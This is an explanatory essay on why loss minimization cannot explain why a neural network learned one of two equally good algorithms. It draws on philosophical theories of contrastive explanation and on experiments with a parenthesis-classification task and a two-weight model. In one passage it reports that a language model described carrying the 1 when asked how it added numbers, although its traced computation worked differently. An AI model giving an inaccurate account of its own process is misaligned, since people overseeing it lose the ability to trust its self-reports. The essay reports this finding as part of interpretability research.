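# Why a neural network learned one algorithm rather than another, and what loss minimization cannot explain

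## Training, loss and one task with two solutions

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers. Programmers choose its overall layout, but training sets the numbers. The network works through examples while an automatic procedure repeatedly changes the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Trained networks can translate languages and write software, but how they do it is mostly not understood in detail. When someone asks why a network ended up working the way it does, a natural answer is that working that way lowers the loss. Whether this is a good answer depends on what the person wanted to know. Philosophers of science have theories about what people want to know when they ask why, and experimenters have trained small networks hundreds of times to see how each one ends up working. A few terms and one simple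 task make both lines of work easier to follow.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a network as layers of small processing units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain, and a weight as the strength of the connection between two units. The first layer takes the input, each layer transforms what it receives and passes the result on, and the last layer gives the output. Changing the weights can change the output for the same input.

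Loss measures how bad the outputs are. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a program that reads a film review and assigns a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. If the review is favourable, the loss on that example is the negative natural logarithm of 0.70, about 0.36. If it is unfavourable, the program gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.30, so the loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.30, about 1.2. The loss is zero when the program gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training lowers the average loss over all the training examples.

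The formula contains the program's probability and the correct label. It contains nothing about the steps by which the program reached that probability, and nothing about inputs outside the training examples. (Some training methods also shrink the weights a little at every step, a practice with the name of weight decay. That is a separate pressure and does not enter the loss as defined here.)

The usual way of lowering the loss is gradient descent. Google's *Linear regression*, a page from an online course, gives an example with seven cars. A program predicts each car's miles per gallon from its weight using a straight line, so it has only two numbers to adjust, the line's slope and its height at zero weight. Both begin at zero, so the program predicts zero miles per gallon for every car, and the loss, in this case the average squared error, is 303.71. The program then calculates the loss's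 rate of change as each number increases, which is −119.7 for the slope and −34.3 for the height. Both rates are negative, so raising either number slightly would reduce the loss. The program raises each number by a hundredth of the size of its rate, to 1.20 and 0.34, and the loss drops to 170.84. After five such steps it is 42.17. Training continues until further steps bring no real improvement.

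The early steps move the slope in the wrong direction. Heavier cars travel fewer miles per gallon, so the final slope must be negative, yet after five steps it is 3.40. Each step of gradient descent depends only on how to reduce the loss from the current values, and at the start almost any change that raises the predictions above zero reduces it. Jurafsky and Martin compare gradient descent to a hiker in a canyon who looks around for the steepest way down, takes a step, and looks around again.

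When the model is a straight line, the loss surface is a simple bowl, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the same lowest point from any start. The loss surface of a network with several layers is more complicated. Jurafsky and Martin warn that descent may get stuck in a hollow well above the lowest point. Training may also succeed in more than one way. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that a great many settings of the weights may reach equally low loss, and that some of them may solve the problem in qualitatively different ways.

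### What the random seed fixes

The starting point of the descent and part of its route depend on chance. A network's weights begin as small random values, and the training program usually goes through the examples in a random order, adjusting the weights after each example or small batch. The computer makes these random choices using a procedure that generates random-looking numbers from an initial number, the random seed. Downey (2025) notes in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, a set of university course slides, that the same seed produces the same behaviour. An experimenter can therefore repeat a training run, or change only the seed and see what differs.

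Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did the second of these on a large scale. They trained 278 copies of a small network on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The copies differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses all fell within a band of 5 per cent. Yang and Park then trained every copy further on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. The cities in each training question came either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. On test questions that mixed the two groups, the copies' best accuracies ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The losses from the first round of training were not exactly equal, but it is hard to predict such a wide spread in accuracy from such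 small differences in loss.

### Outputs and the algorithm behind them

A network's learned algorithm is the procedure it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Different procedures can give the same outputs, so knowing the outputs is not enough to identify the procedure. To add 36 and 59, for example, a program might look up the answer in a stored table, or it might add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic traced the computation inside its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found neither method. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), one path through the network computes the rough size of the sum while a parallel path determines the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1.

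If all these methods worked without error, they would give the same answer to every sum, and we could tell them apart only by looking inside the network. Other pairs of algorithms agree on every training example but disagree on some other input, and testing the network on that input is enough to tell which one it has learned.

### The parenthesis task

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a task with this property in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* The network reads a string of opening and closing parentheses and labels it true or false. Two rules for choosing the label matter here.

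Equal-Count labels a string true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, in any order. Nested also requires that, reading from the left, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. Nested is the usual rule for brackets in algebra or computer code, where each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. In symbols, let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*. Equal-Count requires *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*). Nested also requires *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j* from 1 to *n*.

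*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), which studies the same task, draws each string as a path. The path starts at height zero and goes up one step for each opening parenthesis and down one for each closing parenthesis. Equal-Count accepts every path that ends at zero. Nested accepts only those that also never go below zero. Three strings of four symbols show how the rules compare.

| String | Height after each symbol | Equal-Count | Nested |
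|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | true | false |

The first path climbs to two and returns to zero, and both rules accept it. The second ends two steps below zero. It has one opening parenthesis and three closing ones, so it fails the equal-count condition that both rules share, and both reject it. (The shorter string `())` would fail in the same way, but every string in the data has an even length between 2 and 40.) The rules disagree only on `))((`. Equal-Count accepts it because it has two of each parenthesis. Nested rejects it at the first symbol, a closing parenthesis with no earlier opening parenthesis to match.

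The rules disagree only on strings that satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested, because any string that satisfies Nested also satisfies Equal-Count. Of the sixteen possible strings of four symbols, two satisfy both rules, ten satisfy neither, and four, such as `))((`, satisfy only Equal-Count. The gap widens with longer strings. At twenty symbols, a typical length for this data, 184,756 strings have equal counts and only 16,796 of those are properly nested, so Equal-Count accepts eleven strings for every one that Nested accepts.

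Li and colleagues kept every string on which the two rules disagree out of the training data. They trained each network on 200,000 different strings, using each string five times. Half were properly nested and labeled true, and the other half had unequal counts and were labeled false. Each training string therefore satisfies both rules or neither, so a network that followed either rule exactly and with full confidence would have a training loss of zero. By this measure, Equal-Count and Nested are equally good, whatever they do with other inputs. A network with enough capacity could also, in principle, fit the data by memorizing the training strings and their labels.

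Li and colleagues used two sets of test strings to find out which rule a network had learned. The first contained 1,000 in-distribution strings, which were made by the same recipe as the training data but did not appear in it. Equal-Count and Nested agree on all of these strings, so a perfect score does not show which rule the network learned. The second set contained 1,000 out-of-distribution strings, a kind that training never included. These strings, such as `))((`, have equal counts but improper nesting, so the two rules always give opposite answers. Li and colleagues score this second test by Nested, so a network that rejects all the strings gets 100 per cent and one that accepts them all gets 0. This choice is a convention, because the training labels do not determine the right answer for strings like `))((`.

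The networks were small transformers, the type behind most current language models, with one to three layers and roughly 50,000 to 150,000 weights. For each combination of settings, Li and colleagues used five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data, which made fifteen networks per combination and 270 in all. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the in-distribution strings. On the other strings, some networks behaved much like Nested, while others followed Equal-Count.

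A test of this sort shows which strings a network accepts, but not the steps by which it decides. More than one procedure can pick out the properly nested strings, just as more than one procedure can add 36 and 59. Saying that a network "learned Nested" therefore means only that it learned some algorithm that classifies strings as Nested does.

### Two questions about one network

Suppose one of these networks labels its training strings correctly and rejects strings such as `))((`. The question "Why did it learn Nested?" could mean either of two things.

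- Why did the network reach low loss rather than high loss?
- Why did it learn Nested rather than Equal-Count?

Both questions are about the same network and the same training run, but they compare what happened with different alternatives. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In the first question, the foil is a network that still gets training strings wrong, such as one that accepts `()))`. In the second, the foil is a network that gets every training string right and also accepts `))((`.

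The second question matters because, after training, someone using the network could not tell from familiar strings which rule it had learned, and its answer on `))((` would depend entirely on that rule. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see the same difficulty in AI systems generally, and conclude that standard testing is not enough to establish that a widely used system is safe.

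## Theories of why one thing happened rather than another

In an example that Lipton's *Making a Difference* takes from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, an Indian farmer may explain a famine by the drought, while a World Health Organization official explains it by the government's failure to stock enough food. The farmer wants to know why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, when food stocks were just as low. The official wants to know why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought. The drought and the low stocks both caused the famine, but each explains only one of these contrasts.

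A difference-maker is a cause that bears differently on fact and foil, and so can explain the contrast between them. Philosophers disagree about what a cause must do to qualify, and their accounts lead to different conclusions when someone offers low loss as the reason a network learned Nested.

### How a foil enters the question

People often leave the foil, the alternative that did not happen, unstated. According to *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018), Fred Dretske drew philosophers' attention to contrastive statements in 1972, and Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel then applied the idea to explanation.

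Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, credits his main example to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson. What counts as a good answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on the alternative being considered. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to why he ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but a poor answer to why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden.

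Van Fraassen concludes that a why-question has more parts than its wording shows. The topic, *P*, is the fact. The contrast class, *X*, is the set of alternatives against which someone asks about it, and it may contain several foils. The full question is then "Why *P*, in contrast to the other members of *X*?" It presupposes that *P* is true and that the other members are false. (A question with a false presupposition calls for correction instead of an answer, which becomes important later.)

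A why-question also has a relevance relation, which determines what kind of information would count as an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with van Fraassen's example of a warped electrical conductor. Someone who asks why the conductor is warped may want to know what bent it or, if the shape serves a purpose in a power station, what that purpose is.

An answer must also favour the topic over the rest of the contrast class, and van Fraassen found it hard to define favouring. Hansson had proposed that a good answer makes the topic more probable than the members of the contrast class are on average. But nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by this test the vitamin explains the recovery even if it does nothing. By the same test, a falling barometer would explain a storm.

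In an example Garfinkel gave in 1981, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The story is apocryphal, according to Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, but it shows how a true and relevant answer can miss the question. Garfinkel concluded that what we explain is a "state of affairs together with a definite space of alternatives to it" (quoted in Miller 2018, *Contrastive Explanation*).

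Even if the questioner chooses the alternatives, van Fraassen does not treat explanation as a matter of taste, because the context only selects among factors that really contributed. He discusses a fatal car crash, an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a carriage-builder blames the brakes and a town planner blames the tall shrubs at the corner. Both factors contributed, but the planner takes the state of the car as given and asks what else could have prevented the crash, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given.

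Van Fraassen also makes the bolder claim that context can reverse the direction of an explanation. Normally the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow. In his story, someone built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would have a certain length, so the shadow seems to explain the height. Critics including Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon reply that the builder's wish for such a shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the height. Their reply seems right. A questioner's choice of Equal-Count as the foil for Nested does not determine which causes made the difference between them.

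### Ruling out the foil

On the simplest account, we answer "why A rather than B?" by explaining why A happened and then pointing out that B could not have happened as well. Lipton calls this the exclusion model and connects it with a 1988 paper by Dennis Temple. Temple's own claim, as Miller reports it, was that "why *P* rather than *Q*?" is an ordinary question about a compound fact, *P* and not *Q*. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, points out that when *P* and *Q* cannot both be true, *P* already implies not *Q*, so explaining the compound fact amounts to explaining *P*.

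The exclusion model cannot be complete, because an explanation can work for one foil and fail for another. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs particularly well. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, who has no such advantage, but it does not explain why he won rather than Williams if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. Johnson's victory rules out a victory by either of the others, so on the exclusion model the altitude should explain both results if it explains one.

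The model does not help when the fact and the foil could both have happened. Philosophers usually illustrate this with paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a few of them. If Smith has paresis and Jones does not, and only Smith had syphilis, then the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. But Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from developing it too, so the fact does not exclude the foil.

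Lipton has another objection, which Gijsbers discusses at length. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. If we had to explain why something happened before we could explain why it happened rather than something else, the contrastive question could never be the easier one to answer.

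John Carroll, who shares Temple's view, replied that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with a case that makes this reply hard to maintain. A man repeatedly sticks a knife into his hand and, when someone asks why, says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. He may have explained why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but he hasn't explained why he is stabbing himself.

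### Causes that differ between fact and foil

The philosopher David Lewis gave the foil a larger role in *Causal Explanation* (1986). According to Lewis, someone who asks a contrastive question wants to know something about the fact's causal history that would not also have been true of the foil's, had the foil happened instead. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. Had he gone to Oxford, the invitation would presumably not have been part of the causal history of that trip.

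Lewis also liked places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains. That liking helped to bring him to Melbourne. But it would equally have helped to bring him to any of the other cities, so it is the wrong answer to this question. His account handles the race in the same way: the altitude would have helped Williams to win, but not Christie. (It also implies that nobody can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, a consequence with a bearing on random seeds.)

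Lipton then supposes that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The invitation from Monash would still have been a cause of his going to Melbourne, and it still would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. It therefore passes Lewis's test, but it no longer explains why he chose one place over the other. Similarly, if Smith and Jones both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis does not explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis. Yet it passes the test, because it was a cause of Smith's paresis and could not have been a cause of Jones's.

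One possible repair is to compare kinds of cause instead of particular events. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, going to Oxford would also have required an invitation, so being invited no longer explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. This removes the bad explanation, but it also rules out the invitation when only Monash invited him, and in that case the invitation is a good explanation.

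Lipton's own account starts from the method of difference, an experimental method that John Stuart Mill described. An investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. If the cases share every possible cause but one, and that one is present only where the effect is, it is a cause of the effect. Lipton uses the same comparison to explain effects whose causes we already know. Under his difference condition, the answer to "why *P* rather than *Q*?" must cite a cause of *P* together with, in the wording Miller quotes, "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-*Q*". The invitation from Monash explains the trip only if there was no invitation from Oxford, and Smith's syphilis explains the contrast with Jones only if Jones did not have syphilis.

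Miller compares the two accounts in symbols. *H*(*P*) is the actual history of the fact, *H*(*Q*) is the history the foil would have had, and *H*(not-*Q*) is the actual history in which the foil failed to happen.

- Lewis: an event *c* caused *P* and would not have caused *Q*, where *c* is in *H*(*P*) and not in *H*(*Q*).
- Lipton: an event *c* caused *P*, and a corresponding event *c′* would have caused *Q*, where *c* is in *H*(*P*) and *c′* is not in *H*(not-*Q*).

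Lewis considers whether one event would also belong to an imaginary history in which the foil happened. Lipton checks whether a second event, the counterpart of the first, actually happened. If Oxford also sends an invitation, *c′* has happened and the explanation fails. Miller's version is slightly stricter because it requires that the missing event would have caused the foil, while Lipton's paper leaves this open.

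The table shows how the three accounts apply to the main cases. The entries for the exclusion model rest on the assumption that each proposed answer explains the fact on its own.

| Fact and foil | Proposed answer | Exclusion | Lewis | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, not Oxford; only Monash invited | Monash invited him | explains | explains | explains |
| Melbourne, not Oxford; both invited | Monash invited him | explains | explains | does not |
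| Melbourne, not Oxford; friends in both | He likes to be near friends | explains | does not | does not |
| Smith, not Jones; only Smith had syphilis | Smith had syphilis | does not apply | explains | explains |
| Smith, not Jones; both had syphilis | Smith had syphilis | does not apply | explains | does not |

Lipton's column matches ordinary judgement in every row. But he chose most of these cases himself, which makes the match less impressive, and he admits that his account has difficulties elsewhere.

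### Foils that never happened

A contrast is compatible if both outcomes could have occurred, as when Smith and Jones both develop paresis, and incompatible if they could not, as with going to Melbourne and going to Oxford at the same time. Questions about training runs can involve either kind. "Why did this run produce Nested rather than Equal-Count?" has an incompatible foil, because the same final network cannot both reject and accept `))((`. If only one of two runs learned Nested, we can ask why that run did rather than the other, and this contrast is compatible because both could have learned it.

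Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that philosophers have wrongly treated questions that compare two people and questions that compare two alternatives for one person as versions of the same question. He says that asking why Smith rather than Jones got paresis combines two questions, why Smith became ill and why Jones stayed well. Both answers use the generalization that paresis comes only from untreated syphilis. He calls this a contrast of parallels. Asking why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away needs only one explanation, because whatever explains why he ate it also explains why he didn't throw it away.

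Lipton's condition is easiest to apply when the foil has an actual case of its own, like Jones, but often it has none. A rise in temperature clearly explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there was no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to rise. Similarly, a field explains why a particle passing through it swerved rather than continuing in a straight line, but there was only one particle. The condition is hard to apply in these cases because we have nowhere to look for the missing counterpart, not because the fact and foil are incompatible. They are also incompatible in the Monash and Oxford example, which the condition handles well.

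Lipton leaves this problem open but suggests a way forward. He says we would ideally compare Smith with himself, to see what would have been different about his past if he had stayed well. Since we cannot observe that, we use Jones as a stand-in. Miller reports a similar view from Petri Ylikoski, who calls the second case a surrogate for a claim about what might have happened in the first.

The difficulty is that such claims run backwards in time and are usually vague. If Johnson had lost the race, it might have been because he had trained less or because another runner had trained more. A specific foil makes the claim less vague by narrowing the alternative, from Johnson losing somehow to Johnson losing to Christie, and by holding part of the past fixed. When we compare Smith with Jones, we imagine that Smith had stayed well while everything the two men have in common remained the same,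 including things we don't know about. Lipton thinks an account along these lines could explain the mercury and particle cases, but he does not work it out.

Miller gives a more formal account using structural causal models, which represent a system as a set of variables, with equations that show how the value of each variable depends on the others. To find out what would happen if one variable were different, we change its value and recalculate the rest. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used such models to define explanation, and Miller extends their definition with Lipton's difference condition. He distinguishes counterfactual questions, such as "why *P* rather than *Q*?", where *Q* did not happen, from what he calls bi-factual questions, such as "why *P* this time but *Q* last time?", where both happened.

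His example is a program that classifies a picture of a bird as a crow. If someone asks why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie", the beak and feathers don't explain the choice, because a magpie has them too. A good answer cites a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring. A structural model allows this comparison even without a second picture, because its equations can be used to work out the missing case. The answer is then only as reliable as the equations, and nobody has equations that predict which algorithm a neural network will learn from a given starting point.

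### Whether every explanation has a foil

Some philosophers, called contrastivists, think that every why-question has a foil, even if the question doesn't mention one. Khalifa takes this view in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* (2010). "Why did Jane do well in chemistry?" could mean why Jane did well rather than John, or why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology, and these call for different answers. According to Shan, Ylikoski makes the more modest claim that we can analyse every explanation as contrastive and that this approach is more fruitful. According to Gijsbers, Eric Barnes, whose 1994 paper analysed facts and foils, claimed only that apparently plain explanations are often contrastive.

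Khalifa also holds that the foils worth considering are those a person could reasonably have expected in the circumstances. Nobody needs to explain why two and two make four rather than London being in Asia. But Copernicus's critics could fairly ask why the stars looked fixed rather than shifting, because a moving Earth should make them appear to shift. Equal-Count is clearly a suitable foil, since someone who saw only the training strings and their labels would have good reason to consider it.

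Opponents of contrastivism argue that a question can be clear without a foil. Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick give the example of copper that burns with a green flame. A person may want to know why the flame is green without wondering why it is not red. A contrastivist can always reply that the question means "why green rather than not green?" David-Hillel Ruben calls this rewording "a tedious pleonasm", and he has a point, because a foil that includes every alternative does not narrow the question.

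Ruben proposes that *P* happened rather than *Q* when *P* "eclipsed" *Q*, which roughly means that *P* prevented *Q*. Shan points out that this does not fit the paresis case, because Smith's paresis is not what kept Jones from developing it.

Christopher Hitchcock has a better way to do without special contrastive explanations. He treats "why *P* rather than *Q*?" as an ordinary question about *P*, asked on the assumption that one of the two happened. In his theory, a factor *a* is relevant to *P* if it changes the probability of *P* given what we already take for granted, *b*, so that Pr(*P* | *a*, *b*) ≠ Pr(*P* | *b*). The foil adds "*P* or *Q*" to *b*. This handles the example of the two plays because, if we take it for granted that Lipton saw one of them, we no longer have to explain why he went out, and his taste for contemporary plays is enough.

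Gijsbers defended contrastivism in 2011, mainly because it allows a single treatment of all explanations. By 2018 he had concluded that the two sides were arguing about little more than the word "explanation". A complete explanation of an event would list everything that made a difference to it, and a contrastive explanation gives part of that list. He imagines seeing his colleague Peter fall past his third-floor window. Peter was outside the fifth floor a second earlier, and falling bodies keep falling. These facts explain why Peter is falling past the third floor rather than hovering above it, but they don't explain why he is falling rather than safely indoors, which is what anyone looking out of the window would want to know.

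Shan doubts that this settles much, because if nobody ever gives a complete explanation, as Gijsbers accepts, then in practice there are no non-contrastive explanations and the distinction makes little difference. Gijsbers's account still helps with a plain question such as "why did the network learn Nested?" The fact that training lowers loss can be part of the full explanation without distinguishing Nested from Equal-Count. Once someone names Equal-Count as the foil, both sides of the dispute have to say what would answer the question.

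### Nested rather than Equal-Count

Suppose a training run on the parenthesis task produces a network that follows Nested exactly. The fact that training lowers loss doesn't explain why the network learned Nested rather than Equal-Count, because both rules would bring the training loss to zero.

This answer does not tell us why the network learned Nested rather than Equal-Count, because the same answer with the names exchanged would have been just as good if the run had produced Equal-Count. On the exclusion model, the answer is still good enough if it explains why the network learned Nested, since the network cannot both accept and reject `))((` and there would be nothing further to explain about Equal-Count. That is more a reason to doubt the exclusion model than to accept the answer.

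Lewis's account gives a less definite verdict, because it treats two facts about loss differently. The fact that training lowers loss is like his liking for trains and good company. It would also have been part of the history if the network had learned Equal-Count, so it does not explain the contrast. The low loss of Nested in particular is more like the invitation from Monash. It would have had no role in a history that led to Equal-Count, so on Lewis's account it seems to explain the contrast. Lewis could object that only events are causes, and that a rule's low loss is not an event. This may be right, but then his account avoids the wrong verdict only by relying on a view about what causes are.

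Neither part meets Lipton's condition. Equal-Count also had low loss, just as Oxford sent an invitation in his version of the story. If the foil were instead a rule that accepts `()))`, which has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the low loss of Nested would have no counterpart and the answer would be good.

Hitchcock, who does not think that contrastive explanations are a special kind, arrives at the same result by way of probability. His account starts from the assumption that the network learned one of the two rules exactly. Either rule guarantees a training loss of zero, so hearing that the loss is zero adds no information:

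Pr(Nested | zero loss, Nested or Equal-Count) = Pr(Nested | Nested or Equal-Count)

The failure of the answer therefore does not depend on contrastivism.

The accounts also differ when the foil is another run. Suppose two runs differ only in their random seed, and one learns Nested while the other learns Equal-Count. The exclusion model does not apply, since neither run could prevent the other from learning Nested. Lewis's account is too permissive, as it was with Smith's syphilis. Under it, the steps that lowered the loss in the first run would explain the contrast, because they caused that run to learn Nested and could not have caused anything in the other. Under Lipton's condition they do not explain it, because the other run had steps of the same kind.

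The two runs did have different starting weights, but whether that counts as a difference depends on how we describe the cause. If the cause is "random starting weights", both runs had them, so there is no difference. If it is "these particular starting weights", only one run had them, but the same is true of any two runs with different seeds, so the explanation is too easy to give. Lipton acknowledges that his account leaves open how to describe a cause. For a single patient like Smith, there may be no good way to decide. With networks, an experimenter can train hundreds more and see which features of the starting weights regularly lead to Nested.

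## Why low loss cannot explain a choice between equally good algorithms

The reasoning about Nested and Equal-Count also applies to tasks that don't involve parentheses. Let A and B be any two algorithms that a network could have learned from the same training data, and suppose it learned A. The argument has three premises.

1. Only something that bears differently on A and B can explain why the network learned A rather than B.
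2. An explanation by loss cites only that training lowers loss and that A has low loss.
3. A and B have equal loss.

It follows that an explanation by loss cannot explain why the network learned A rather than B.

Premise 1 is the idea behind Lipton's difference condition, and it fits ordinary practice. He mentions a fire that had both a spark and the oxygen in the air among its causes. Normally we explain the fire by the spark, and a likely reason is that the oxygen was also there when nothing was burning. (Lewis's looser test might accept the low loss of A, so premise 1 sides with Lipton.)

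Premise 2 is a definition, so anyone who adds a further fact, such as where the training run started, is giving a different explanation. Premise 3 is a claim about particular algorithms and may be false. Two real algorithms may never have exactly the same loss, and even if they do, an added penalty such as weight decay can favour one of them. But if premise 3 is true, the conclusion follows as it did for Nested and Equal-Count, because every fact in the explanation is equally true of B.

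Loss minimization still explains why the network ended with low loss rather than high loss, and why it learned A or B rather than a worse algorithm C, such as a rule that accepts `()))`. If the network had been using C, and descent did not get stuck there, small changes to the weights would have reduced the loss and training would have moved away from C. But loss minimization does not explain why the network learned one of A and B rather than the other.

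### Two weights and one training case

A model with only two weights is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. There is one training case, in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. The loss is the squared error:

*L* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)²

Any two weights that add up to 1 give a loss of zero. On a graph with one weight on each axis, these pairs form a straight line, and the loss surface is a trough with that line as its floor.

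The loss changes at the same rate, 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1), as either weight increases, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and the gap between them, *w*₁ − *w*₂, stays constant. Suppose training starts at (0.8, 0), where the output is 0.8, the loss is 0.04 and both rates are −0.4. If each step subtracts a tenth of the current rate from each weight, the first step leads to (0.84, 0.04) and the second to (0.864, 0.064). The output has to rise by 0.2 in total, split equally between the weights, so training ends at (0.9, 0.1). Similarly, training that starts at (0, 0.8) ends at (0.1, 0.9).

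Both models now give exactly 1 on the training case. But if the first input is 1 and the second is 0, one model outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1.

| Start | Loss at start | End | Loss at end | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.04 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.9 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.04 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, −0.3) | 0.64 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

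All the models multiply and add in the same way and differ only in how much weight they give each input, so calling them different algorithms would be an exaggeration. The weightings represent algorithms here because they produce the same outputs on the training data and different outputs elsewhere.

The third row helps with the earlier problem of how to describe starting weights as a cause. Runs that start at (0.8, 0) and (0.5, −0.3) end at the same place because both starts have a gap of 0.8 between the weights. So that gap, rather than the exact starting values, explains why a run ended at (0.9, 0.1) rather than (0.1, 0.9).

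The result also holds for larger linear models. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that when such a model has more weights than the data can determine, gradient descent on the squared error never moves in directions that do not affect the training outputs. It therefore ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar situation in epidemic forecasting. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time *D* they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and the data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 and *D* = 5 days give the same early growth as β = 0.4 and *D* = 10 days. D'Amour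 and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent from various starting values of *D*. The fitted models matched the early data equally well, but their predictions of peak infections could differ by orders of magnitude.

The scale of the inputs can also affect which solution training reaches. If we double the first input, the training case becomes (2, 1), still with a target of 1. The loss is now (2*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², which changes twice as fast with *w*₁ as with *w*₂. When both weights start at zero, *w*₁ therefore grows twice as fast as *w*₂, and training ends at (0.4, 0.2). The first input now contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the output and the second contributes 0.2, whereas each contributed half before the doubling. The general formula in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the same weights.

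Scale can have this effect in real networks too. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures that each contained a circle and a square. Each shape's colour predicted the label 90 per cent of the time. When the circle was larger than the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour, and it could do so even when that colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's.

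Hermann and colleagues found little bias of this kind in linear models, even though the two-weight model, which shows it, is linear. The difference probably comes from the data. In their experiments, the two features sometimes predicted different labels, so the training data distinguished between them. A linear model fitted to enough varied data has a single best setting of the weights, and doubling an input only halves its weight. With one training case there is no single best setting, so the scale of the inputs can influence where training ends.

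### A complete record of the run

Lewis calls the whole truth about an event's causal history its "whole explanation". In his example of a car crash, the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner all helped to cause it, and each had causes of its own. Someone who knew the whole explanation of why the network learned A might have nothing left to ask about B, but Lewis thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know a whole explanation.

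Gijsbers also doubts that anyone ever gives a full explanation, but this reply is not sufficient for a training run. A programmer can save the starting weights, the order of the examples and every change to every weight. Running the program again with the same seed should reproduce the result. The record would leave out some earlier history, such as why the programmer chose those data, but it would cover the run in far more detail than any record of a car crash could.

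A better reply is that such a record is not an explanation by loss, because it includes the starting weights and the order of the data, which premise 2 excludes. The objection therefore shows that something explains why the network learned A rather than B, which is consistent with the argument.

Someone could have a complete record of the run from (0.8, 0), including the starting weights, the target and every step, and still not know that the gap between the weights decided where the run ended, or that their sum at the start made no difference. We know this from the algebra, and we could also have found it out by trying other starts. Lewis notes that an explanation can fail because the listener cannot separate the relevant information from the rest. That would be a serious obstacle in a run with 100,000 weights and thousands of steps.

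### Final value, shape and history

The other two objections are that loss is more than its final value at the end of training. Loss also has a shape, which is how it varies across all possible settings of the weights, including how steeply it slopes at each point. And it has a history, which is how it fell during a particular run and which changes in the network made it fall. Premise 2 allows an explanation to cite only the final value and the general fact that training lowers loss, not the shape or the history.

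Restricting the argument to the final loss is compatible with the fact that gradient descent follows the slope at the current weights and makes no use of the final value. In the doubled example, the model came to rely mainly on the first input, rather than on both equally, because the loss fell twice as steeply in that direction. That explanation from the slope is a good one, but it differs from "because that lowers the loss", which would have been equally true if the model had ended with equal contributions from both inputs.

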